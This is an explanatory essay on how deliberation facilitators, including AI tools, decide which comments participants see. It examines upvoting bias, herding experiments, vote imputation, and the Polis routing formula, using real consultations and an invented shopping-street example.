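# How an AI facilitator should decide which voices surface in group deliberation

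## Why someone has to choose what a group hears

Group deliberation is discussion in which people trade reasons about a shared question before anyone settles it. It happens in juries, town meetings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. A convener, often a council or a ministry, commissions the discussion, frames the question and sets the rules. A facilitator runs it, and decides who speaks, what participants see and what goes into the report. Facilitating used to be a person's job, but software now does part of it, and in a large online consultation a ranking formula or a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) may do most of it. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) describes a review of 50 cases from 22 countries in which governments and civic groups use AI for jobs such as facilitating, moderating and making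 sense of large numbers of comments.

Facilitators have to choose because people's attention is limited. If 8,000 people each spoke for one minute, the meeting would last more than five days without a break. Written comments are quicker to collect, but somebody still has to read them all.

### A few minutes each

In early 2025 Warren County in Kentucky, whose main city is Bowling Green, asked its residents what the area should be like in 2050. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, ran the consultation with a local firm. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* reports that nearly 8,000 residents shared 3,940 ideas and responded to them over a million times. That is roughly 130 responses per person, so the average participant reacted to about one idea in thirty. Reading the whole list at ten seconds an idea would have taken about eleven hours. Sam Ford, a co-founder of the local firm,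 told StateScoop, a news site on state government, that "the more successful you are, the harder it becomes to do something with it".

The county used Polis, open-source software that shows participants short statements one at a time and asks them to agree, disagree or pass. The convener writes some of the statements, and participants write others. Polis then groups participants by how they voted and reports where the groups agree and disagree.

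Bowling Green was unusually large, but attention is also scarce in much smaller Polis conversations. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed the votes from 119 of them. The median conversation had 128 statements and the largest had 7,378. The median first visit lasted 239 seconds, and the median participant voted on 28 statements during it. Only 8.5% of participants were recorded returning for a second session, though the true share may be higher because Polis tracks identity loosely. The median participant voted on 15% of the available statements where conveners kept admitting new ones and 93% where they admitted few, in about the same amount of time. Across the conversations, a 10% increase in statements was associated with only about 2% more votes per participant.

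Across all the conversations combined, fewer than half of the statements participants submitted therefore got a vote from anyone but their author. Most of the statements without such votes were in large conversations, since nearly nine in ten statements in the median conversation got at least one. Moderation is probably a major reason, since conveners rejected about 45% of all submitted statements.

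Remesh is a commercial platform on which a moderator poses open questions, and participants type short answers and vote on a sample of one another's. A statistical model then predicts how they would have voted on the rest. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) used it with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, they report that a typical session lasts 15 to 60 minutes and includes around ten open questions. That leaves at most about six minutes per question to write an answer and read other people's. The United Nations has run more than 60 such dialogues, including in Yemen, Iraq and Haiti.

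A facilitator that shows every comment in the order it arrived is still choosing what the group hears. A list with the newest comment on top favours whoever posts last, and an open microphone favours whoever is willing to keep talking. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that town halls privilege people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, and that unlimited commenting online lets a few voices crowd out the rest. Keeping the group small avoids much of the problem, which is why citizens' assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 members. But someone still has to pick those members, and almost the whole population is left out.

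### What the discussion is supposed to provide

Theorists of deliberative democracy hold that a collective decision gets its legitimacy from the discussion behind it, and that this discussion requires more than counting opinions. They want participants to give reasons, weigh those of others, treat each other with respect, and have an equal opportunity to influence the result. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) traces these demands through the literature. It cites James Fishkin and Robert Luskin, who hold that discussion should be both civil and comprehensive, meaning that views "held by significant portions of the population" get attention. The phrase doesn't specify how large a portion must be to count as significant, and much of the argument about minorities depends on that threshold.

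People can't weigh an argument they never see. When a participant sees 28 statements out of several hundred, whoever selected those 28 has decided which of the group's arguments that person can weigh.

Software can rank uncivil comments lower to protect respect, since a trader who sees only the other side's rudest comments will think worse of that side. But such a filter can also keep some people from being heard. Revel and colleagues point to earlier research in which civility classifiers disproportionately flagged comments in African-American English and comments about encounters with racism.

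Equal influence is the aim that facilitators can most easily seem to meet while failing to meet it. Everyone in a Polis conversation may be free to submit a statement through the same form. But Enríquez and colleagues ask for an equal opportunity "to contribute and be heard", and the opportunity to be heard is harder to provide. Someone whose comment nobody saw had a chance to contribute but not to be heard, and usually won't know it because, as Gelauff notes, Polis doesn't tell participants whether a moderator let their statement in.

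### Five points of choice

Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, sums up the governing of a large online discussion as settling "who says what when", and compares the algorithms that do it to a parliament's rules of order. In practice there are five places where someone, or some software, makes that choice:

1. whom to invite
2. who speaks next
3. which comment to show next
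4. which comments to put on the slate
5. what to write in the summary

The convener usually decides whom to invite. On Polis, that mostly means choosing where to advertise the link and when to send reminders. This determines who can take part, and it is the hardest choice to check afterwards because people who never heard of the consultation don't appear in its data. What Jigsaw calls the "largest town hall in United States history" drew about 5% of Warren County's roughly 150,000 residents.

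Who speaks next matters most in live discussion, because everyone else has to wait while one person talks. A chair handles this with a queue, a time limit or a glance at someone who has been quiet. The order matters less online, where people can write at the same time, but some platforms still cap how often one person may comment. Somebody also always speaks first. In Gelauff's data, the median convener had written 23 statements before any participant voted, and these made up about 18% of all the statements in the median conversation by its end.

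The choice of which comments to show determines exposure, meaning how many participants see a contribution and how early. Grossi distinguishes between showing everyone the same ranked list and sending different comments to different people, as Polis does. Either way, a comment must first pass moderation. Horowitz (2025) reported in *BG 2050* that Bowling Green's residents had submitted about 5,500 statements by early March, and that nearly 3,500 remained after moderators removed the others, mainly for redundancy. Removing duplicates is often harmless, but two people can want the same thing for different reasons, and a moderator who merges their statements discards one of those reasons.

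Gelauff's figures are weak evidence that moderators don't also weed out opinions they dislike. Rejected statements drew about nine percentage points less agreement than other statements in the same conversation, and additional passes accounted for most of that gap. Participants did not disagree with them significantly more often. This pattern fits unclear or irrelevant statements better than suppressed dissent. However, the figures cover only rejected statements that had already collected ten votes, so they leave out any that moderators rejected before participants could vote.

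The slate is the small set of contributions that the facilitator picks to be shown, discussed or passed on. It has a fixed number of places, k, which is small because screen space, agenda time and a minister's attention are limited. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, observe that facilitators make such selections before, during and after a process, to prepare the next round or to write a report. They also ask what makes an opinion deserve a place, such as being the most popular, the most consensual or the most disruptive. Any rule for filling the slate has to answer that question. Counting approvals, drawing lots, looking for agreement across opposed groups and giving each sizeable group a share are different answers, and they can produce very different slates from the same votes.

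The summary comes last and may be all that the decision-maker reads. In Bowling Green's consultation, What Could BG Be?, an AI tool sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics and wrote the text. The public report has a category called "Other" for a limited discussion of international relations and local taxation. A language model made the judgement that taxation belonged there. According to the BG 2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), eight groups of volunteers then read the residents' feedback alongside their own brainstorming, and their recommendations became nine priority initiatives. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that every such compression determines what stays visible and what disappears. Hafid and colleagues cite evidence that summaries by language models tend to under-represent minority voices.

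These choices compound. A comment that few people see gets few votes, which makes it less likely to be chosen for the slate, and a comment left off the slate will probably be left out of the summary too. A fair rule at the fourth point cannot bring back someone the convener left out at the first.

### The approval matrix

Most of the rules for choosing comments use an approval matrix, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each comment. A cell is 1 if the participant approves of the comment, 0 if not, and unknown if the participant never responded. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) notes that choosing k comments from this matrix is mathematically the same as electing a committee of k members when voters may approve as many candidates as they like. Facilitators can therefore borrow from the long-established theory of elections.

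In practice, most cells in a vote matrix are empty. Bowling Green's matrix had about 31 million cells, and residents filled about 3% of them. Grossi explains that people come and go, new ideas keep arriving, and eventually there are too many for one person to consider. Some methods cannot run with missing votes, so the platforms fill them in. Polis uses the average vote the comment received, while Remesh estimates each missing vote from the comment's wording and from how people with similar votes responded.

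Filling in missing votes can misrepresent a group even when most of the guesses are right. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model predicts 75% of the missing votes correctly but lowers a proposal's apparent approval from 80% to 40%. In another example, one group supports proposal A and opposes proposal B, while a second group wants the reverse. A model that predicts 50% support for everything treats both groups equally but erases their disagreement. When Lequeu and colleagues tested real models on four consultations with almost 90,000 participants, models of similar accuracy differed substantially in how well they preserved the overall pattern of opinion. Grossi has a more basic worry, that filling in a vote attributes to people an attitude they never agreed to. This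 worry is fair because the guessed votes help decide which comments everyone else sees.

The matrix also leaves out, by design, the reason behind an approval and how much is at stake for the person who gives it.

### A street and a hundred people

An invented example makes the rules easier to compare. A town is debating whether to close a shopping street to cars. The 100 participants are 55 residents, 35 traders, and 10 disabled residents who need a car to reach the door. They have written sixteen comments, and the only one whose wording matters is c1, "keep car access for people who cannot walk far". Everyone has voted on every comment, so the matrix has no unknown cells. The table shows how many people in each group approve of each comment.

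| Comment | Residents (55) | Traders (35) | Disabled residents (10) | Everyone (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 to a10, each | 55 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| b1 to b3, each | 0 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| x | 27 | 21 | 0 | 48 |
| y | 22 | 27 | 0 | 49 |
| c1 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 18 |

All 55 residents approve of the same ten comments, and no one else approves of any of them. All the traders approve of b1, b2 and b3. Comments x and y each split both groups, with x more popular among residents and y among traders. The disabled residents and eight traders approve of c1.

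Anyone could quickly read all sixteen comments, but the town meeting has time to discuss only k of them. Knowing exactly who approves of which comments does not settle which k to choose. The residents could lose nine of their ten comments and still have one on the slate that they all approve of, but the disabled residents approve only of c1.

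## Upvoting and its bias toward majorities and early comments

Upvoting ranks comments by how many people approve of them and fills the slate from the top. The facilitator adds up each column of the approval matrix and takes the k columns with the largest totals. Reddit and Stack Overflow order contributions in roughly this way, and some researchers call this method engagement ranking.

On the shopping street, each of the residents' ten comments has 55 approvals and no other comment has more than 49. A meeting with time for five comments would discuss five of the residents' ten, chosen by some tie-break, and a meeting with time for ten would discuss all ten. In both cases the 35 traders and the 10 disabled residents, 45 people out of 100, approve of none of the comments discussed. Comment y would come eleventh, x twelfth, the traders' own three comments next, and c1, the comment about car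 access, last of the sixteen.

This happens even though everyone voted sincerely and nobody organised a campaign, because upvoting totals each column separately. The total for a2 is 55 whether or not its supporters already have a1 on the slate, so even a majority of 51 can take every place if it agrees on enough comments.

The number of comments the majority writes matters too. If the residents had written only a1, a slate of five would hold a1, y, x and two of the traders' comments, and only the disabled residents would be unrepresented. A moderator could get the same result by merging the residents' ten comments if they all made the same point, but not if they were ten different proposals that appealed to the same people. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, cites earlier work showing that popularity ranking can overrepresent majority perspectives and fill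 the top of a discussion with near-repeats. The size of the problem in a real consultation depends on how closely the largest group votes together. Researchers have measured it by running upvoting and other methods on the same votes.

### How an early lead grows

On the invented street everyone read every comment, so it made no difference who wrote first. In a real discussion people vote on what they see, and what they see depends on earlier votes. An early comment collects a few approvals before later ones appear. Those approvals move it up the list, where more people read and approve it, some of them partly because the number beside it is already high. An early lead therefore brings further gains whether or not the comment deserved the lead, an effect sociologists call cumulative advantage.

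In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of early upvotes on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. In 2022 they gave one or two anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions and compared them with untouched questions, 22,856 in all. The upvotes raised a question's rank and visibility and made it more likely to get an answer. Within four weeks, 18.4% of the people whose questions had received these upvotes answered someone else's question, compared with 16.3% of the other askers. If a consultation works similarly, people whose comments rank low early will also contribute less later.

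Three effects can give an early comment more approvals, and they need different remedies. The first is time on display. If 100 people read a discussion each hour and 40% of them approve of each of two comments, then by noon the comment posted at nine has 120 approvals and the one posted at eleven has 40. Dividing each comment's approvals by its number of readers removes this difference. The second is position bias, the extra attention that comments get for being near the top of the page. The third is herding, the tendency to approve of something because others visibly have.

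### Experiments on herding

Popular comments may simply be good ones, so the surest way to detect herding is to assign votes at random. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) did this in a five-month experiment with 101,281 comments on a social news site. They gave some comments an artificial up-vote and others a down-vote, and left a control group alone. MIT News reported that the next person to see an artificially up-voted comment was 32% more likely to up-vote it than an untreated one, and that these comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average.

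Position can't easily explain this, because the site ordered comments by time. On Reddit, a vote can also move a comment up or down, as Glenski and Weninger point out in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016). Taylor explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013) that the artificial votes led more people to vote, but that he and his colleagues found little evidence that these were a different kind of person. At least part of the effect therefore came from people changing their judgement.

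Artificial down-votes had much less lasting effect, because some people added their own down-votes while others corrected them, and the two reactions cancelled out. Positive herding appeared in politics, culture and society, and business, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news. A debate about closing a street is probably most like politics.

Glenski and Weninger repeated the experiment on Reddit, where scores do affect position. A single random up-vote raised a post's final score by 11% on average but had no such effect on comments. A single random down-vote cut a comment's final score by 37%. These averages are less precise than they look because Reddit scores are extremely skewed, with a few items collecting thousands of votes. The contrast with the time-ordered site still makes sense, because a down-voted comment on Reddit drops in the list and only the top 200 comments appear by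 default, so people who might have corrected the vote may never see it. One early opponent could therefore do considerable harm to a minority's comment on such a site.

Herding isn't universal. *Culling the herd* (2016) reports real-world experiments on likes for video on demand, and suggests that people may be less prone to herding when they have enough outside information about quality. Residents who walk down a street every day may be harder to sway about its traffic than about an unfamiliar drainage proposal.

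### Parallel music markets

Cumulative advantage can also make the outcome depend partly on luck, but a single discussion can't reveal this because it runs only once. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) therefore ran the same market many times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 unknown songs to listen to, rate and download. Some participants saw only the names of bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every song in every world started with zero downloads.

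In their first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in random positions for each person, so the download counts could influence people but popular songs had no better place on the screen. The second experiment listed the songs in a single column with the most downloaded on top. Visible counts made success more unequal in all eight worlds of each experiment. They also made success less predictable, so the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Both effects were stronger with the sorted column. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere in the rankings.

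The difference between the two experiments shows only roughly how much sorting adds to the effect of visible scores, because the researchers also changed the layout from a grid to a column when they sorted the songs.

Later choices can partly undo early luck. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, reanalysed the music data and compared each song's popularity with its appeal to people who had seen no counts. The correlation rose between the first and second half of the downloads in 15 of 16 worlds. On average, it rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with random positions and from 0.58 to 0.66 with the sorted list. This weakens the claim that early votes settle everything. However, the correction takes time and many voters, and it may come a week too late for a comment that has just missed a place on the agenda.

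Hashemi and colleagues mainly set out to run a similar experiment on language models. They gave 13 models 48 new song titles, and each simulated listener picked four sets of lyrics to read and said which it would recommend. When the models saw earlier recommendation counts, their choices moved away from their independent choices about nine times as far as people's had in the random grid, and about four times as far in the sorted list. The comparison is loose because the models read lyrics and the people heard music. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level on the sorted list, so newer models may herd even less. But the models' choices did not reliably correct themselves as people's had. A facilitator that asks several AI systems to rate comments in turn should therefore keep each from seeing the others' scores.

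Herding among people can also bias AI systems. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* notes that a search system that favours highly ranked or early comments can compound the advantage those comments already have. A language model that summarises only the top hundred comments would do the same, even if the order in which it reads them had no effect.

### Evidence from ordinary voting

On most platforms a comment's score determines its position, so ordinary statistics struggle to separate their effects. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) tried to do this in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, using data from three question-and-answer sites on English, mathematics and computing. They used instrumental variables, which affect the outcome only through the suspected cause. These were how soon an answer arrived after the question and whether it came first, second or later.

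Compared with this method, plain regression overstated the effect of early votes on later ones by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. It understated the effect of early position by a factor of 1.9 on the English site, but hardly at all on the mathematics site. Much of what looks like herding may therefore be due to position bias or answer quality. The estimates are valid only if an answer's arrival time affects later votes solely through its early votes and position, which nobody can test with such data. If quick answers are systematically better or worse than slow ones, the estimates are wrong.

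There is some evidence that the earliest comments are slightly worse. In *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*, Ye, Grogan and colleagues (2024) studied 96,123 posts and about 3.16 million comments from mental-health forums on Reddit, using a language model to rate every comment for qualities such as relevance and empathy. Comments from the first half hour scored lower than those from the next half hour, yet earlier comments tended to get more upvotes. The top tenth of comments in Reddit's ranking scored lower on average than the next tenth.

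Ye and colleagues then simulated voters who arrive evenly over time and vote at random on whatever comments exist. Early comments got more upvotes in the simulation too, but their advantage among real voters was larger. Ye and colleagues suggest that position explains the difference. It probably explains some of it, but real readers tend to arrive soon after a post appears, which alone would give early comments more votes than they got in the simulation.

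Order matters on formal ballots as well. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, analysed 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes from online organisations whose members vote in proportion to the digital tokens they own. Choices listed first received 7.7 percentage points more of the voting power than otherwise similar choices. Choices that expressed approval of the proposal received 27.1 points more, and those the proposal's author voted for received 58.8 points more. Among proposals where the author voted, excluding the author's own tokens reduced the advantage of the author's choice from 45.6 to 29.7 points, so most of it came from other voters.

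These associations may not be causal, because proposal authors write the list of choices and set its order. They may list first the choice they expect to win, and they may vote for choices that would have won anyway. But voters on these ballots can normally see who wrote the proposal, how that person voted and the running tally, all of which could encourage herding. Balietti and colleagues also cite research on political elections, including some in California that assign ballot order by lottery. It finds that being listed first helps, especially in contests voters know little about. Online consultations often start with a similar imbalance because conveners tend to write the first statements. On a platform that ranked statements by approvals, those would have the most time to collect approvals.

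### Remedies for the timing bias

**Hidden scores.** The facilitator can hide each comment's score until a person has voted on it, so that the score doesn't sway their vote. Dev and colleagues recommend this but warn that voters may turn to other cues, such as the writer's reputation. Hiding scores also does little to reduce the advantage of being listed first. If the list is still sorted by score, the top comments still get the most readers, and people can guess why they are there.

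Shuffling the list into a **random order** for each participant gives all the comments available at that moment an equal chance of a good position. Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which random order produced the least biased ratings, while sorting by popularity produced inconsistent ones. But random order also showed people a lot of uninteresting material, which can drive them away. A large consultation has enough votes to spread out. Divided evenly, Bowling Green's responses would have come to about 250 per idea. A small consultation may end up with too few votes on anything. Late comments still have less time to collect votes, which is one reason Polis gives new comments a bonus when choosing what to show.

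A smaller change is to shuffle only tied comments. Reddit puts the earlier of two tied comments first. When Ye and colleagues broke ties at random in the final rankings, the average quality of the top tenth of comments rose above that of the next tenth. They did not test a platform that broke ties at random from the start.

**Delayed ranking.** Dev and colleagues suggest blocking votes for a fixed period, based on how long contributions usually take to arrive, so that the first few can't build up a lead. On the forums that Ye and colleagues studied, 93% of comments arrived within 24 hours, so a one-day delay would let nearly all of them arrive before voting starts. This is harder in a month-long consultation, where a comment posted in the third week will compete with comments that already have votes unless the facilitator delays all voting until submissions close. By then, many of the early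 participants may have left.

**Time-weighted votes.** A facilitator can let votes lose weight as they age. If a vote's weight halves every day, 80 approvals from two days ago count as 20, and a comment with 25 approvals from today overtakes them. This keeps the list current, but it favours whoever posts or campaigns last. It also gives someone who voted on Monday less influence than someone who voted on Wednesday, and there is no obvious principle for deciding how fast the weight should fall.

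**The Wilson lower bound.** Ranking by approval rate instead of the number of approvals corrects for time on display, but it puts a comment with one approval from one voter at the very top. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, allows for how little a few votes reveal. It gives a range of plausible values for the approval rate the comment would have if many more people voted, and the facilitator ranks comments by the bottom of that range. If a share p of n voters approve, the lower bound is

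[p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for the usual 95% interval.

| Approvals | Voters | Approval rate | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 80% | 0.49 |
| 9 | 10 | 90% | 0.60 |
| 80 | 100 | 80% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 0.72 |

A comment with 9 approvals from 10 voters ranks below one with 80 from 100, because ten votes are weak evidence. But a comment with approvals from all of its first 10 voters can rank above the one with 80, which would be impossible if the facilitator ranked comments by their number of approvals.

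Two comments in the table both have 80% approval, but the formula gives them 0.49 and 0.71 only because one has had more voters. If the facilitator uses these scores to decide what people see, the less seen comment has fewer chances to catch up. The formula also treats votes as independent, so 100 people following one another count as 100 separate judgements. And it requires the number of people who saw a comment and didn't approve, which a site with only an upvote button doesn't record.

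Researchers have also tried to estimate what the votes would have been without bias. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) proposes a statistical correction for both position bias and herding, and argues that earlier methods failed to remove the two at once. Such a correction may produce better rankings, but it requires participants to trust a statistical model rather than a vote count.

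Most consultations could probably remove much of the timing bias, with few drawbacks, by showing comments in random order, hiding their scores, and applying the Wilson bound at the end. This wouldn't help the 45 people on the shopping street, because everyone in that example voted on every comment, so there is no timing bias to remove. With 100 voters per comment, the Wilson bound is 0.45 for each of the residents' ten comments and 0.12 for c1, and the order of all sixteen comments stays the same. Time-weighting wouldn't change the slate either, unless the groups voted at different times.

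Removing the timing bias can even strengthen the majority's advantage. When early luck affects the ranking, a minority's comment occasionally gets a good start and stays visible. Counting approvals more accurately removes these lucky starts, so the largest group's comments reach the top more reliably.

### The case for upvoting

Upvoting still has advantages. A facilitator can explain it in one sentence, and if the convener publishes the votes, anyone with a spreadsheet can check the result. The facilitator doesn't have to sort people into traders and residents, or guess how someone would have voted on a comment they never saw. Each approval adds one to a comment's total, whoever gives it, so a convener who wanted to favour one side would have to do it elsewhere, such as in the invitations or the moderation.

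It also produces the slate with the most total approvals. Five of the residents' comments have 275 approvals between them, and replacing one with c1 would lower the total by 37. People who object to guaranteeing a small group a place can fairly ask why 18 people's approval should outweigh 55 people's.

Their objection is strongest when the slate has only one place. Upvoting then does as well as any rule could, because a1 leaves 45 people with nothing they approve of and no other comment on the street leaves fewer. With three places, a1, b1 and c1 would together give each of the 100 people at least one comment they approve of, but upvoting would choose three of the residents' comments and still leave out the same 45.

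## Deciding which comment each participant sees next

Everyone on the shopping street voted on all sixteen comments, but most online discussions are too large for that, and a comment can get approvals only from people who see it. Suppose the software shows c1, the comment about car access, to twenty people who all happen to be residents from the largest group. It will get no approvals, even though 18 people in the town would have supported it, and no rule for filling the slate can correct for that using those votes alone.

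Polis's developers call choosing each person's next comment "routing", and the rule or program that does it is a router. Grossi describes the task as picking the comments that would "best support" the deliberation, and leaves open what that should mean. Existing routers are based on quite different interpretations of it.

### New comments and promising ones

A router can show a participant a new comment to find out what people think of it, or one that has done well so far to learn more about it. Statisticians call the first exploration and the second exploitation, and methods for balancing them are called multi-armed bandit algorithms. The name comes from a gambler who must play several slot machines to work out which pays best.

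In *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys*, Velez (2024) used a bandit algorithm in a survey of 820 Americans. Respondents each named an issue that mattered to them, and a language model turned the answers into short topics. Each person then rated their own topic and eight others. The algorithm favoured topics with high ratings but kept showing topics with few ratings, since those early ratings might be too low. Velez had started the list with eight topics from Gallup polls, and respondents' own topics were often rated higher than Gallup's.

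A bandit algorithm is good at finding winners, but a deliberating group also needs to hear arguments that won't win. In *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021) argue that the usual algorithm can give nearly all the exposure to one winner, and propose sharing exposure in proportion to merit. If merit meant approval rate, one of the residents' comments would get about three times as much exposure as c1 (55% against 18%). Velez suggests that researchers who want the full range of answers, including rare ones, may do better to pick items with equal probability.

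Another option is to ignore popularity and even out the number of votes each idea gets. *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) describes All Our Ideas, a website that shows people two ideas at a time and asks which is better. Its "catch up" rule weights each pair by 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of votes on that pair so far, so a pair with no votes is ten times as likely to come up as a pair with nine. A cap stops any one pair from coming up too often. New York City's government used the site to collect ideas for its sustainability plan, and residents added 464 ideas to the 25 that officials had written. Without the catch-up rule, the officials' ideas would have collected more votes simply because they were there first. But the rule also makes people spend as much time on hopeless ideas as on good ones.

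### Polis's formula

Polis combines these approaches. It gives every comment a priority, and the chance that a comment comes up next is its priority divided by the total for all the comments that the participant could still get. Gelauff sets out the formula from the source code:

priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

- S is the number of votes on the comment so far, counting agreements, disagreements and passes.
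- a is the smoothed agreement rate, (A + 1)/(S + 2), where A is the number of agreements.
- p is the smoothed pass rate, (P + 1)/(S + 2), where P is the number of passes.
- E is the comment's extremity. Polis draws a two-dimensional map that places people with similar votes close together, and E is the comment's distance from the centre of that map.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, who built the software, give a reason for each part of the formula in *Polis* (2021). The agreement rate favours comments that could build consensus. The pass rate holds back comments that people skip, which The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* treats as a sign of unclear wording or irrelevance. Extremity favours comments that help place people on the map. The last term, a bonus for new comments, starts at 9 and falls to 5 after five votes, 3 after ten and 2 after fifteen. Squaring the product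 makes all the differences larger.

The formula has no separate term for disagreements, but they count against a comment because they raise S without raising A. The table shows the priority for several voting records, with E set to zero.

| Votes so far | a | 1 − p | Bonus | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.00 | 5.06 |
| 3 agree | 0.80 | 0.80 | 6.28 | 16.14 |
| 3 disagree | 0.20 | 0.80 | 6.28 | 1.01 |
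| 3 pass | 0.20 | 0.20 | 6.28 | 0.06 |
| 10 agree | 0.92 | 0.92 | 3.00 | 6.35 |
| 10 disagree | 0.08 | 0.92 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| 10 agree, 10 disagree | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 | 0.51 |
| 30 agree | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| 30 disagree | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.13 | 0.001 |

After ten votes, a comment that everyone agreed with is 121 times as likely to come up as one that everyone disagreed with. Their agreement rates are 11/12 and 1/12, and the other terms are equal, so the ratio is 11 squared, or 121. After thirty votes, it is 31 squared, or 961.

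The bonus does help new comments. A comment with no votes has about ten times the priority of one with twenty evenly divided votes. But three initial agreements more than triple a new comment's priority, while three disagreements cut it to a fifth. Luck in the first few votes can therefore affect how often a comment is shown, even if nobody sees a score and there is no herding. Small and colleagues also acknowledge that, despite the bonus, earlier comments are more likely to be seen and collect more votes.

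### What this means for an unpopular view

Three passes cut a new comment's priority to about one-eightieth of its starting value. A pass lowers priority more than a disagreement does because it raises the pass rate as well as lowering the agreement rate. In a conversation with 99 other comments, each with a priority of 1, the comment would come up about once in 1,600 draws after those three passes.

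This could easily happen to c1. If its first three voters are drawn at random from the 100 people on the street, there is a 55% chance that none of them supports it. They might well pass, since people who can walk to the shops may have no opinion about car access for those who can't. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, mentions a similar worry that experts' comments may attract passes because of their technical language. If people who don't support c1 vote against it instead of passing, there is still about a one in eight chance that its first ten votes are all disagreements, which would reduce its priority to roughly a hundredth of a new comment's.

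Extremity can have the opposite effect, because a comment that one camp likes and another rejects tends to lie far from the centre of the map, which raises its priority. The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* confirms that more divisive comments are more likely to be seen. But to cancel the 121 to 1 disadvantage, the rejected comment's (1 + E) would have to be 11 times as large as the popular one's. The gap is smaller for a comment with some support. Once everyone on the street had voted, one of the residents' comments would have nearly nine times c1's priority at equal extremity, so c1's (1 + E) would have to be about three times as large to make up the difference.

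That isn't very likely. The map has only two dimensions, and the residents' ten matching comments would largely determine the main one. Small and colleagues report that in a Taiwanese consultation about Uber, the two dimensions captured about 28% of the variation in people's votes. A concern that cuts across the main divisions can end up near the centre, however much it matters to the people who have it. A comment that nearly everyone rejects, whatever their camp, also does little to separate the camps. The extremity term probably helps the larger of two opposing camps more than it helps ten people with a problem of their own.

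There is a reasonable case for showing rejected comments less. If thirty people from a fair cross-section of the town have all disagreed with a comment, a thirty-first vote adds little information and may be more useful on another comment. Janssens and Van De Putte (2026), in *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation*, accept that approvals may affect a proposal's exposure, but only after enough people have inspected it. Otherwise, they warn, a feedback loop can keep mediocre proposals above better ones. Three passes are far too few to meet that condition. They also argue that participants should see a diverse range of proposals, including those from minorities, and a comment's unpopularity is no reason to exclude it from that range.

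The Computational Democracy Project points out that any comment the moderators accept might appear to any participant at any time. This is true because the smoothing keeps every priority above zero, but a comment with a priority of 0.001 is very unlikely to appear.

### What happened in 119 conversations

How much routing matters depends on how many comments there are. Gelauff searched the web for public data from Polis conversations and found 271 usable sets, then kept the 119 that had at least 100 voters and a clear voting period. They contain about 6.5 million votes. He classified 48 of the conversations as exhaustible, meaning participants tended to vote on most of the available comments, and 64 as open-ended.

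The router mainly affects the order in which people see comments in exhaustible conversations, where the median participant got through 93% of them. In open-ended conversations, where the median was 15%, it determines whether people see a comment at all. People in exhaustible conversations also cast slightly more votes in their first session, a median of 33 against 27, and about a third voted on everything they could. Gelauff suggests that a visible end encourages people to finish, but the two kinds of conversation also had different conveners, topics and publics.

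A convener largely decides whether a conversation will be exhaustible or open-ended by choosing how many comments to admit. In 59 of the 115 conversations with a known moderation policy, comments appeared only after a moderator had accepted them. Moderators rejected 45% of comments overall, and large conversations account for much of that figure. The median rejection rate was 14% in exhaustible conversations and 30% in open-ended ones.

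Participants disagreed more often with the conveners' opening comments (29% of votes) than with one another's comments (17%). In 61% of the conversations, the convener added more comments after voting had started. Of these added comments, 9.8% closely resembled an earlier comment by a participant, while 0.2% closely resembled a later one. Some of the added comments were probably rewordings, since a convener who wants to fix a comment has to reject it and submit a new version, which starts without the old one's votes.

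When someone submits a comment, Polis automatically records that they agree with it. Gelauff tried to predict submitters' real opinions of their own comments from their other votes. He could do this for about half of the 14,105 comments he examined, and he predicted disagreement for 18.5% of them. People may submit a view they don't hold to see how others react. But the method predicted only slightly more agreement with people's own comments than with the next comment they voted on, so it is probably too imprecise for the 18.5% figure to be reliable.

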